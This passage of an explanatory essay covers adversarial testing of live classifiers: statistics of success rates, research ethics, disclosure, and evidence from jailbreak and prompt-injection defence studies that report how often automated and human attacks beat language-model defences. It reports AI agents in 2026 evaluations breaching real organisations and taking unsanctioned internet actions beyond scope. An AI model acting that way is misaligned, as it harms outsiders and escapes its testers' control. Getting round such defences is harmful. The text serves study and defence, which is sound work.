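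If the attack tried 50 versions of each photograph, the tester should also try 50 versions with random noise, because the best of 50 will look much more effective than a single one. The tester should also compare the attack with the kind of noise it starts from. The label-only attack from 2026 starts with patchy noise, which fooled one model at a much smaller perturbation size than plain noise did. If patchy noise alone does as well as the full attack, the search contributed nothing.

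### Whether people still see the same thing

A picture can look altered even when the perturbation is small. Panebianco and colleagues showed 127 people a mixture of unaltered pictures and adversarial examples from four attacks, all with the same perturbation limit of 0.05 per pixel. People rated how altered each picture looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered). For the four attacks, 82%, 63%, 27% and 9% of ratings were 0 or 1.

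The survey needed unaltered pictures for comparison because people who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher suspicion ratings to every picture, altered or not. Without that comparison, some of their suspicion would have counted against the attacks. The survey went out through student mailing lists and social media, so the respondents were probably mostly under 30, and other groups might be easier or harder to fool.

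A test should first ask people what a picture shows, because asking whether it looks altered doesn't establish that. Each person should see only one version of each picture so that they can't compare. If the altered picture no longer looks like a cat to most people, then "not a cat" is the correct label and the attack has failed. For malware, the equivalent check is to run the altered file on an isolated machine and see whether it still does its damage.

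### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it succeeds in all of n independent trials with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives the lowest p reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For five successes in five trials, that is 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. After n failures in a row, setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. For a mixed result from a large sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

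| Result | Success rates it supports |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | Above 5% |
| 3 of 3 | Above 37% |
| 5 of 5 | Above 55% |
| 0 of 60 | Below about 5% |
| 100 of 200 | 43% to 57% |

Some of the best-known early attacks on commercial services belong near the top of this table. The 2017 attack that made Google's classifier label the skiing picture as a dog counts as one success in one trial, as does its 2019 successor, which needed fewer queries.

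In the formulas, each trial is a separate picture, however many queries the attack makes. An attack that sends 5,000 versions of one photograph is one trial, and ten crops of the same photograph are not ten independent trials. The tester should also choose pictures at random from the kind that the system handles and fix their number before starting, because adding pictures until the rate looks impressive usually makes the reported rate too high.

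Comparing two attacks takes more data than measuring one. If separate samples of 200 photographs give 100 successes for the optimised attack and 80 for cropping, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of nearly 10, so the true difference could be close to zero. Testing both attacks on the same 200 photographs reduces the margin. Suppose 70 photographs fool the classifier either way, 30 only with the optimised attack, and 10 only with cropping. The difference is still 10 points, but the margin falls to about 6, because photographs on which both attacks succeed or both fail no longer add noise.

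### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the tester looked in the wrong place. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

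The toy spam filter shows why larger samples don't solve the problem. With 1,000 candidate words, 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs get the eight-word message through. A tester who tries 5,000 random pairs has a 64% chance of finding none of them. The tester can then correctly conclude that fewer than about 0.06% of pairs work, but that could still be 300 pairs, and a spammer needs only one. Lowd and Meek's method of starting near the decision boundary would soon find one. Random sampling limits how often random inputs could succeed, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker who chooses the inputs could find one that works.

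Casper and colleagues argue that testers have to guess which inputs are worth trying, so their results reflect their guesses. They add that a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to those particular inputs without fixing the flaw, and that outsiders can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Their evidence is a survey of earlier research, in which gradient-based attacks dominate for image models. For language models, they note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023, came from white-box attacks on open models. A tester without gradients can miss weaknesses that someone with a good substitute model would find.

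A working auditor replied on the blog mathbabe a few weeks after the paper appeared. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) argues that an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and that finding the cause is the engineers' job. The auditor doesn't have to guess at inputs, because companies can supply records of how the system treated real people. This is a good answer for a hiring tool that may discriminate, but a much weaker one for an attack, because past records can't contain a trick that nobody has tried yet.

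In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because what it reveals is certain to be the system's own behaviour, but they accept that it is not always enough. They suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption decides who has to prove what. A failed attack does not overturn a presumption that a filter is safe, but it adds little support for it. If the filter is instead presumed unsafe, the provider has to supply the evidence of safety, and a few hundred failed queries from an outsider won't be enough.

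Casper and colleagues are right about failed attacks on live classifiers, but their argument doesn't weaken the evidence from successful ones. A report on a failed test should therefore make a narrow claim, such as "this attack, with at most 500 queries per picture, fooled the filter on none of 60 pictures between 2 and 13 March". The tester can strengthen this claim with a positive control, by running the same code, with the same file format and resizing, on a model they own and know to be weak. If the attack fails there too, the code is probably at fault. The owner can provide the best further evidence by attacking the deployed classifier with white-box access.

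### When the service answers in sentences

Some services describe a picture in a sentence instead of choosing a label, so testers have to decide whether "an animal running through snow" counts as "dog". When there are thousands of answers, they often use an automated grader, usually a language model, whose mistakes matter most when real successes are rare.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are real successes. The grader recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. It reports 18 real successes and 49 false ones, so the published rate is 6.7% and the true rate is 2%. If t is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then

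true rate = (reported rate − f)/(t − f) = (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02.

To estimate t and f, people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing which answers came from an attack. The correction is sensitive to sampling error in these estimates. If the grader wrongly accepts five of 100 sampled failures, f could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the true rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. When the grader accepts only 67 answers, it is better for people to read all of them and a sample of the rejected ones.

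A language model used as a grader should receive only the service's answer, because text an attacker wrote to mislead one model may mislead another. Attacks can also produce strange answers that the grader misjudges more often than usual, so the sample used to check the grader has to include them. If the grader is itself a rented service, it can change without notice, so it needs its own control inputs.

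### A checklist for published claims

| Question to ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers attack? | The "cloud service" was their own server, or they bought access from a reseller |
| When did they attack it? | The paper gives no dates and no control results |
| What counted as success? | Any new label counted, even "ski" in place of "skiing" |
| In what form did the pictures arrive? | The researchers altered them after resizing, or never saved them as files |
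| Did the final pictures work more than once? | The attack stopped at the first wrong label and nobody repeated the query |
| How well did simpler methods do? | The paper has no baselines, or compares hundreds of attempts with a single sample of noise |
| Did people check the pictures? | The paper relies on perturbation size alone |
| How many separate pictures did they use? | The paper shows a handful, or counts queries as trials |
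| Who chose the pictures? | The researchers picked them after seeing some results |
| Who graded answers in free text? | The paper gives no error rate for its automated grader |
| What does the paper conclude from failures? | It calls the system secure, but the attack never succeeded on any model |

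## Protecting people during the test and after publication

A test that meets every item on that checklist can still hurt people. A banned picture becomes public if a live filter fails to block it, and an employee may have to look at the picture if the filter's result is uncertain.

### Who can be hurt

In the marketplace example, nine of the tester's cropped photographs of vaping devices stayed public for 48 hours. Any visitor, including a teenager, could have seen an advertisement for a banned product. The harm is small with a vaping device but could be serious with a working phishing page or a graphic picture of an injury.

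Moderators review the images that the filter flags or can't classify. Reviewing 5,000 test images at 30 seconds each takes nearly 42 hours, while real complaints wait. If the images are violent or sexual, moderators also have to look at them without being told why.

Other customers suffer if the test slows the service. A detector that compares uploads across all accounts, as Blacklight does, may also flag an honest seller whose photograph resembles the tester's.

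Testers can easily forget the people in their test data. Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services using photographs from a public collection that includes pictures of people, and report that they followed its licence. But a licence is an agreement with whoever compiled the collection, and the people in the photographs may never have heard of it. A tester who needs only pictures of objects or animals can avoid the problem by taking new photographs.

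A test can unintentionally reach third parties. A mistyped address can send a malicious attachment to a stranger. A provider may also pass pictures with low-confidence classifications to an outside contractor whose staff never agreed to a test.

### Four principles applied to one test

Computer security researchers often base their ethical reviews on *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, a guide for medical and behavioural research, to computing, and sets out four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest.

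It also recommends asking whether a study could harm humans, not only whether it has human subjects. A researcher who tests a classifier by sending it pictures is collecting data about software, so an ethics board might decide that the study has no human subjects. But she also adds to the moderators' queue and records their decisions. US research rules count manipulating a person's environment for research as an intervention, so the moderators may be human subjects even under those rules.

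Respect for persons usually requires informed consent, which means telling people about the project and its risks, making sure they understand, and letting them refuse. Moderators who knew which listings were tests would treat them differently. An ethics board can waive consent if four conditions hold:

1. The study poses no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
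3. The study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
4. Where appropriate, the subjects learn about the study afterwards.

A test that uses photographs of vaping devices probably meets the first condition, because these moderators see such photographs every week. The third condition is harder to meet, because the marketplace could tell all its moderators that it will run tests in March, without saying which listings are involved, and let anyone who objects work on other queues. This notice would change their behaviour only slightly, so the board should still require it and waive only the disclosure of which listings are involved.

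*The Menlo Report* accepts that a provider can sometimes consent on behalf of its customers when asking each of them would be impracticable. This is reasonable for the thousands of visitors who might glimpse a listing. It is less convincing for 20 moderators, who are easy to ask but may not feel free to refuse their employer.

Beneficence means reducing the likely harm and increasing the likely benefit. The number of photographs in a test affects both. For a success rate near 50%, going from 200 photographs to 800 narrows the margin of error from about 7 points to about 3.5, but gives the moderators four times as much work. If the marketplace would repair the filter at a 43% success rate as readily as at 57%, the extra 600 photographs are hard to justify. Ten photographs, however, may be too few to give a useful estimate, which would waste the moderators' time.

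The risks should also be compared with what people already experience in ordinary use. This comparison is sensible for pictures of vaping devices but can be misused for worse material, because a moderator who sees 50 violent pictures a day may still be harmed by ten more.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of a test and who benefits. The marketplace that agrees to a test bears the burden, while rivals with similar filters can learn from the published result. This is acceptable because researchers may choose partners for their willingness to cooperate. But they should not choose people merely for convenience, for example by sending every test listing to the night shift because its moderators are the least likely to complain.

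The fourth principle covers legal checks, openness about methods and results, and accountability. An ethics board's waiver doesn't remove legal liability. In the marketplace test, accountability requires a log that lets the provider find every test listing afterwards. Openness is more difficult, because a full account of the method would also help people who sell banned goods. Xiao and colleagues point out that the Menlo principles don't resolve how to disclose a vulnerability responsibly.

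### Safeguards and their costs

Most safeguards make a test slightly less realistic or less informative.

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | What it may cost the test |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's own accounts | Other account holders | New accounts may face stricter checks than old ones |
| Private visibility | Users | The service may check private posts less carefully |
| Harmless stand-in content | Users and moderators | The filter may handle the real content differently |
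| Low query rate | Other customers and moderators | The model has more time to change during the test |
| Deletion of personal data | People in the data | Outsiders have less to check |
| Stop conditions | Everyone | The test may end without a clear result |

Posting test content privately protects users best, but the test is valid only if private posts go through the same filter and reviewers as public ones. A marketplace that cooperates with the tester can avoid this problem by processing each test listing as if it were public, then showing it only to the tester and a second test account.

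When content is too harmful to upload, the provider can set up a copy of the filter that treats a harmless object, such as a teapot, as banned, and the tester can try to get pictures of teapots past it. This measures how well the account limits and monitoring resist a search for images that get through, but not how well the real filter recognises violence. To measure that, staff who already handle violent material can run an offline test on pictures the company already holds. The choice of content also affects the testers, and Liu and colleagues included their own team's wellbeing in their ethical review.

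Testers should set the query rate to suit the slowest part of the system, which is often human review. Sending 5,000 pictures to an image filter at one per second takes 83 minutes. That may not strain the servers, but if the filter passes a tenth of the pictures to moderators, they will have 500 to review, which is more than four hours of work.

*The Menlo Report* recommends that researchers protect risky data carefully and destroy it after a reasonable period. The period has to be long enough for others to check the results. In the marketplace test, the tester can keep the altered photographs, the dates and the filter's outputs, because they don't identify anyone. She should delete the moderators' names and any messages from buyers as soon as she no longer needs them to contact those people.

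A stop condition should be specific enough that two people would agree when it has been met. For example, "stop if the average response takes twice as long as it did before the test" is better than "stop if the service slows down." Stopping the script isn't enough, because pictures that have already passed the classifier stay public, so the provider also needs a way to remove all the test accounts' listings at once. The tester should also prepare a list of people to notify if something goes wrong. If too many people are affected to contact them all, it may be best to tell a service provider who can limit the damage.

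### Deceiving the provider's staff

The marketplace's moderators believe that each test listing comes from a real seller, so the test deceives them even if their employer has approved it. In a study of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, no one in the kernel project had approved the deception.

Developers anywhere can propose changes to the Linux kernel, called patches, and experienced developers called maintainers review them. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches under false identities, according to the official report quoted in Cook (2021), *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they sent five patches from two invented accounts. The study, which they called "hypocrite commits", tested whether the maintainers,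 who were in effect the filter, would catch deliberate faults.

The dispute became widely known in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, banned the whole university from contributing (Tom's Hardware, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*). The Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose all the faulty patches and withdraw their paper. They apologised the next day (University of Minnesota, *Linux incident*). They accepted that they had wasted the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission" (reposted in Slashdot, *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*). In May their department apologised again for an "inappropriately designed" project (University of Minnesota, *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021).

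Xiao and colleagues propose three conditions under which deception in security research can be justified. Researchers must use the least deceptive method that would work, the value of the study must warrant the deception, and bystanders must face little or no harm.

The Linux study fails the first condition. The researchers could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission, agreed on a way to block the patches before they reached users, and still kept the individual reviewers unaware. They could also have studied old patches that had introduced faults by accident, without deceiving anyone.

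The study's value is debatable. Whether a malicious contributor can slip a fault into the kernel is an important question, and a real attacker would not publish the results. But five patches were too few to show much about how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if the reviewers had accepted all five, the true acceptance rate could have been as low as 55%.

The harm to users was small because, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, none of the buggy code reached the main version of the kernel. The harm to developers was greater. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader notes that a reviewer had spent time trying to mentor the fake contributor. Another counts 85 developers thanked in the official report for rechecking the university's earlier work. The ban also affected people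 at the university who had nothing to do with the study.

Some of this was only an indirect result of the five patches. Kroah-Hartman imposed the ban after the university sent a new set of patches in April 2021, and the Linux Foundation's advisory board later judged that those appeared to be in good faith. But the earlier deception had given him reason to be suspicious, and loss of trust is a predictable result of deceiving people.

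Commenters on LWN also disagreed about whether this was a serious ethical breach. One of the researchers who had first complained about the study argued that wasted time is a harm, and that a research group can't approve its own experiments on people. Another reader objected that companies routinely send their staff fake phishing emails without asking them. A third replied that somebody senior authorises those emails, and that employees have usually accepted such monitoring as a condition of their job. The reply is convincing because, although an employer's permission doesn't replace the employees' consent, it means that someone in charge knows about the test, can stop it, and answers to the staff.

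Deceiving a provider's moderators is acceptable if management has approved the test, the content is no worse than their usual work, and nobody uses the results to judge individuals. The debriefing also needs care because, as *The Menlo Report* notes, people can sometimes suffer more from learning about a deception than from the deception itself. A moderator who learns that she approved six fake listings may worry about her job, but a report on the whole team's results would not single her out.

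### When the provider would refuse

Suppose a company sells schools a photo-sharing service and advertises that it blocks sexual images. Parents complain that it doesn't, and the company refuses all outside tests. Should a researcher test it anyway?

The main argument for breaking a provider's terms of service to run a test is that the provider shouldn't be able to suppress evidence of its own failures, particularly when those failures harm children. Even a provider that agrees to a test may try to steer the research, according to Xiao and colleagues, and bounty programmes may require silence or a long delay before publication. They recommend that researchers approach risk as journalists do, accepting that a newspaper can avoid all risk only by not publishing. A researcher may reasonably decide that the result is worth the consequences of breaking the terms.

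The argument against testing without the provider's cooperation is partly that the researcher lacks information. She doesn't know whether a blocked picture goes to a contractor, a head teacher or the police, and she has no contact who can tell her that the test is causing trouble. The security team can't distinguish her from an attacker and may spend a weekend investigating. She is also a poor judge of whether the public interest justifies the test, because she wants to publish the result.

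These objections apply mostly to tests that affect other people. A researcher who uploads 20 harmless stand-in pictures from her own account, to an album that nobody else can see, costs the company almost nothing. But if the test needs real sexual images, or posts that pupils can see, no public benefit is likely to justify doing it without permission. A new test is also harder to justify if other evidence would suffice. For example, parents may have kept records of the pictures their children saw, which would show the failure.

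A test without consent is defensible in a fairly narrow set of cases. The public should have a strong interest in the answer, and there should be no gentler way to get it. The test should be small, use harmless content and avoid deceiving people, and someone independent should review the plan first. University ethics boards can do this, although *The Menlo Report* warns that they may lack the technical knowledge to recognise risky computer research. Independent researchers often have no board and would have to ask an outside expert.

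A predicted refusal from the provider is a weaker justification than an actual one, since the prediction may be wrong. The researcher should usually ask, but she should get legal advice first because a written refusal creates a risk. The personal risk also varies between researchers. Xiao and colleagues contrast a tenured professor with a graduate student on a visa, who could lose the right to stay in the country after a fraud conviction. A senior researcher who thinks a test is worth the risk shouldn't have a student run it.

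### When software agents run the test

Testers increasingly delegate work to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Two disclosures in 2026 show that an agent can go beyond the permitted scope even when the testers are experienced.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The organisations were not supposed to be part of the tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

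A short trial may also prove little about an agent's safety. Ten of the institute's 122 runs, or 8.2%, included an unsanctioned action. If each run of another test had the same independent risk, five runs would have a 65% chance of showing no unsanctioned action, and 50 runs would have a 99% chance of showing at least one. These percentages are only illustrative, because the risk could be much lower or higher for another agent with another task.

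A human tester can read a scope document and ask about an unclear entry. An agent with the goal of getting a photograph past a marketplace's filter may treat a second marketplace as useful practice. An instruction to stay in scope helps, but the software around the agent has to enforce it. For a test of a live filter, this involves the following measures:

- The network blocks every address by default and allows only the service under test.
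- The agent has login details only for the test accounts, and cannot create new accounts or spend money.
- A separate program, which the agent cannot change, counts the queries and cuts the connection at the limit.
- Another separate program records every connection, and a person reads the record during the test.
- Before the first real query, the tester tries to reach a forbidden address from the agent's environment and confirms that the attempt fails.

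The last measure is particularly relevant to the Anthropic case, where the evaluations were misconfigured. The tester should repeat the check after every change to the setup. Live monitoring also matters, because a record read only at the end of the month can't prevent harm to an outsider.

An agent that contacts only one permitted service can still affect others, because that service may itself send emails, fetch web pages or pass files to other companies. The tester should ask the provider to turn off those functions for the test accounts.

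### Whom to tell, and how long to wait

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected provider about a flaw first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. The first report should go to the provider's security team. If a shop rents its filter from a cloud company, the tester should make sure the cloud company also gets the report, because only it can retrain the model. The developers of a published defence or model that failed may also need to know, since other companies may rely on it.

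Criminals may start using a published trick within a day, while a provider may need months to retrain and check a classifier, so the right time to publish depends partly on how long the fix takes. For example, suppose five criminals already know a trick, publication would raise the number to 100, and the provider needs 60 days to fix the flaw. Publishing immediately gives 100 × 60 = 6,000 criminal-days of exposure, compared with 5 × 60 = 300 if publication waits for the fix.

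Now suppose the provider ignores private reports and would start work only after publication. Silence then adds five criminal-days of harm every day, so it would take 1,200 days, more than three years, to match the harm from publication. If 50 criminals already know the trick, it would take only 120 days. The best choice therefore depends heavily on how many attackers already know the trick, which the tester can rarely find out.

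A fixed deadline, such as the usual 90 days, means the tester doesn't have to guess when to publish. It gives a cooperative provider time to act and an idle one a reason to start. The tester can extend the deadline if the provider is making progress, or shorten it if criminals are already using the flaw. Publication also helps customers, who can add checks of their own once they know a filter is weak.

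Many weaknesses in classifiers have no complete fix. If a provider trains a model on the adversarial examples in a report, an attacker can search for new ones. The provider can still make the attack harder or less harmful, for example by sending more pictures to moderators, monitoring for similar queries, or scrambling the input as Gmail now does. The timetable for publication should therefore depend on when the provider can put such a measure in place. If no useful measure exists, a long delay protects nobody, and the tester can publish the success rate and the general method while withholding the material that would make an attack easy.

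When several providers share a flaw, the tester should tell them all on the same day and give them one publication date. Otherwise the first provider's fix or announcement may reveal the flaw in the others' products. A national computer emergency response team or another neutral coordinator can help if there are dozens of providers. The tester will still miss some, because nobody has a list of every service that runs a similar classifier. Publishing a general description of the flaw may be the only way to warn those providers.

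### Three published choices

Two studies from earlier sections and one new one took different approaches to protecting people. In the new one, *ADVERSA*, the independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an automated attacker to hold 15 conversations with three commercial language models. In four of the conversations, a panel of AI graders judged that the model had complied with a harmful request. The experiment took 65 minutes.

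| | Nasr and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Owiredu-Ashley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gmail's malware detection | Four image-labelling services | Three language models |
| Permission | From the Gmail team, in advance | None reported; possible breach of terms acknowledged | None reported |
| When the provider heard | Before the live test | When a conference accepted the paper | Not before publication |
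| Fix | In use before publication | None | None |
| Kept back | Attack code | Nothing | Successful prompts and two of the five test goals |
| Released | Defence code | Attack code and data | Other code, records and scores |

The Gmail study protected people best, and Nasr and colleagues got the affected team's approval to publish. But they all worked for Google or Google DeepMind at the time of the research, so permission was much easier to get than it would be for an outsider. Needing approval also meant that the team could block publication. The published result is unflattering to Gmail, which suggests that the team didn't misuse that power, though outsiders can't tell what a less cooperative team would have done.

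In the study of four services, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have broken terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated testing. They describe such testing as standard practice in security research and say it was necessary to understand how vulnerable real systems are. They used properly registered accounts, paid any fees, and kept the number and rate of queries low.

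Their defence of the live test is fairly good. Laboratory success rates are a poor guide to live ones, so the test produced evidence they couldn't have got from a local model. It also posed little risk to people, because a labelling service returns its answer only to the customer who asked, and nobody else had to see the altered photographs. Their appeal to standard practice adds little, since a common practice can still be wrong. They don't say whether they asked any of the four companies for permission, which would have been a natural first step.

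Liu and colleagues' approach to disclosure is harder to defend. They argue that the usual process is less applicable because the attack exploits a general weakness of neural networks rather than a particular bug, so they linked their notices to the paper's acceptance. The companies couldn't fix the weakness by repairing a line of code, but they could have increased their monitoring, and they had good reason to want to know that an attack often needed only 20 queries. An earlier notice would have been little burden to the researchers.

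Owiredu-Ashley gives a similar reason for not notifying Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publication, namely that the kinds of persuasion that worked were already well known. Yet the paper withholds the exact prompts because they could help people misuse the models. These two positions are difficult to reconcile. If the prompts are too ordinary to report to the companies, withholding them protects little. A familiar method can have an unusually effective version, which would justify keeping the prompts from the public, but that is also a reason to send them to the companies privately.

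The paper also states that the study did not need review by an ethics board because its subjects were commercial interfaces. That is reasonable if only software reads the conversations. But if a company sends suspicious conversations to human reviewers, the study affects those reviewers just as a filter test affects moderators.

### Withholding and replication

Withholding attack material makes misuse harder, but it also makes the research harder to check. The last section described several ways an attack can appear to work when it doesn't, and outsiders can detect many of them only with the code, the altered files or the complete answers. Other companies may also want the code to test their own systems.

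Withholding an attack's code protects people less if the attack is easy to rebuild. The Gmail attack adapts a published method and targets a published model, so a skilled programmer could probably recreate it from the description. Withholding the code mainly stops people without that skill, who may still be a large share of those who would misuse it. The paper offers universities access to the code, but this leaves out independent researchers and companies that want to test their own file scanners.

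Releasing attack tools can also undo the protection gained by withholding other material. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the successful prompts but lists a language model specially trained to attack other models among the released tools. If others can download that model, they can use it to generate new prompts, so withholding the original ones offers limited protection.

Liu and colleagues released everything under a licence that requires responsible use. The licence may influence a company or a university, but it will not deter a criminal who is willing to post banned pictures. Their better argument is that open publication motivates providers to build stronger defences, and that relying on hidden scores gives providers false confidence. This argument would apply equally if they had published the paper immediately and released the code three months later.

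Code is often of limited use for replicating a test of a live system, because nobody can repeat the original experiment once the provider has fixed or replaced the model. The records of the original queries, with their dates and answers, are then the best evidence. Researchers can often publish most of these records safely, particularly after a fix. They can also run the same attack on a public model, so others can check that the method works without touching a live service.

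If some material has to stay private, somebody has to decide who may see it. In the Gmail and language-model studies, the researchers handle requests themselves, so they can turn away the people most likely to find a mistake. A conference or university could instead hold the material and publish the rules for access. It could also have an independent reviewer run the code before publication and report whether the main results hold, which would let readers trust those results without making the attack public.

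## Whether practising attacks prepares defenders

The precautions in the last section cost time, money and some realism. The usual reason for paying those costs is that practising attacks makes defenders readier for real ones. That argument depends on five premises:

1. Real attackers will have the same kind of access as the testers.
2. Practice finds failures that the defenders' own tests miss.
3. Providers turn the findings into fixes.
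4. The fixes, and the skills people gain, also work against attacks that nobody practised.
5. The gain to defenders is larger than the help the work gives to attackers.

A "readier" provider may have patched a flaw, so that one known attack no longer works. It may have a trained team that notices and stops new attacks faster than before. Or it may have a robust system, on which new attacks fail even when nobody is watching. Only the last two kinds of readiness depend on the fourth premise.

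### Whether real attackers have the same access

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies have no immediate need for classifiers that resist attack, but even they consider black-box evasion by someone with ordinary query access realistic. They call white-box attacks impractical because an attacker who can get a company's model and training data usually has easier ways to do harm. They cite a 2021 experiment in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

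A model is hard to keep secret once customers have a copy. In one of Raff and colleagues' cases, outsiders took apart an antivirus product from the company Cylance and found a list that the product used to avoid false alarms. They got malware past the product by adding text from that list to the malware. Google had itself published the file-type classifier that Gmail used.

Full knowledge of a defence can also matter less than one might expect. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and Carlini, who also worked on the Gmail study, and their colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models. One defence, MELON, runs the model twice with different instructions and looks for suspicious actions that occur both times. An automated search got past it 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% with full information.

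It is more doubtful that real attackers have as much computing power. The 2025 team assumed an attacker with a lot of it because they wanted to know whether they could break each defence, not how much computation that would take. Practising such attacks does little to prepare a provider for a phisher who only stretches a logo in a photo editor.

### What the designers' own tests miss

The best evidence for the second premise comes from academic research, where designers of defences publish their own test results and other people can check them. In 2017 almost none of these designers tested their work with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether the newer defences were sound by attacking 13 of them from three leading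 machine-learning conferences. In all 13 cases, accuracy under attack fell substantially below what the designers had claimed, and in most it fell to the level of a model with no defence. They sent the results to every group of designers. One group didn't reply, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The attackers used only well-known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. Others had given the attack the wrong goal, a fault the paper links to five of the 13 defences. Suppose, for example, that a system accepts a picture only if its filter score is below 3 and a separate detector's score is below 1, but the designer tests it with an attack that looks for the lowest sum of the two scores.

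| Picture | Filter score | Detector score | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | The detector blocks it |
| B | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | It passes |

The attack chooses picture A and fails, although picture B would have worked. More computing power wouldn't help, because A has the lower total. The designer may then conclude that the system is safe.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they tested. In a random sample, that result would support a failure rate above 79%, but they picked these defences to illustrate different ideas. They did make the selection before they knew the results, and they reported every case.

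*The Attacker Moves Second* repeated the exercise five years later on 12 defences for language models. Each tries to stop either jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, or prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of the 2025 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
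| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that labels text safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

The researchers checked the successes by hand. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table is not a ranking of the defences. The filters in the third row are the most similar to the classifiers in earlier sections, but the automated attack on them had access to their confidence scores, which many live services hide.

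People did even better than the automated attacks. The team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who had limited information about the systems they attacked. On a selected set of tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These counts depend on how many people tried each defence, so they are a poor measure of how strong each defence is.

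The 100% is a collective figure, so the number of participants matters. If each person had an independent 1% chance of beating a defence, a crowd of 500 would have a 99% chance of at least one success, while an in-house team of five would have a 5% chance. A public contest can therefore find failures that a competent internal team would probably miss.

These two studies are better evidence for outside testing than for black-box testing. Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 13 defences with white-box access, including the source code. The designers had the same access, so what they lacked was a determined opponent. A provider that wants such an opponent should give some outsiders its code. Live black-box tests are useful because they can reveal failures in how the parts of a system fit together, as in Gmail.

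### A patched flaw

The Gmail study is the clearest case of a finding that led to a fix. Nasr and colleagues report that none of the attacks they describe still works on the deployed system. Their modest goal was to make sure that the file-type classifier was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection, not to solve the problem of adversarial examples.

It was also an unusually favourable case, because the testers worked for Google and the weak component was easy to replace. The Cylance case is closer to what an outsider can expect. According to Raff and colleagues, the company's remedy reportedly included a more robust model.

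There was nothing to patch in most of the 13 defences from 2020, because they hadn't made their models more robust. The sensible response is to stop relying on such a defence, so the finding is still useful to a company that was about to adopt one.

Practising attacks can lead to patched flaws, but a few published successes don't show how often this happens, because companies have more reason to publicise a repair than a report they ignored.

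### A system that stays robust

The toy spam filter shows how a provider can patch a flaw and remain almost as exposed as before. Suppose a test shows that adding "agenda" and "minutes" gets the eight-word spam message through, and the provider sets both weights to zero. That attack now fails, but eight other words still weigh −0.6, and adding any two of them gets the message through by lowering its sum from 4.0 to 2.8.

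A better fix is to limit how much all the harmless words together can subtract, say to 0.9. The spam message then scores at least 3.1, whatever the spammer adds, so the filter blocks it. This works even against words that nobody has tried, but it also blocks some honest messages, such as one with the same eight suspicious words and five harmless ones, which used to score 1.0 and pass. The limit only protects against added words. A spammer who also removes one suspicious word can still get the score down to 2.6.

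Many published fixes work against familiar attacks but fail against new ones. MetaSecAlign trains a language model on known attacks. Attacks from a standard, fixed set succeeded against the trained model 2% of the time, but the new attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded 96% of the time. In the Gmail study, adversarial training also failed once attacks were larger than those the model had practised on.

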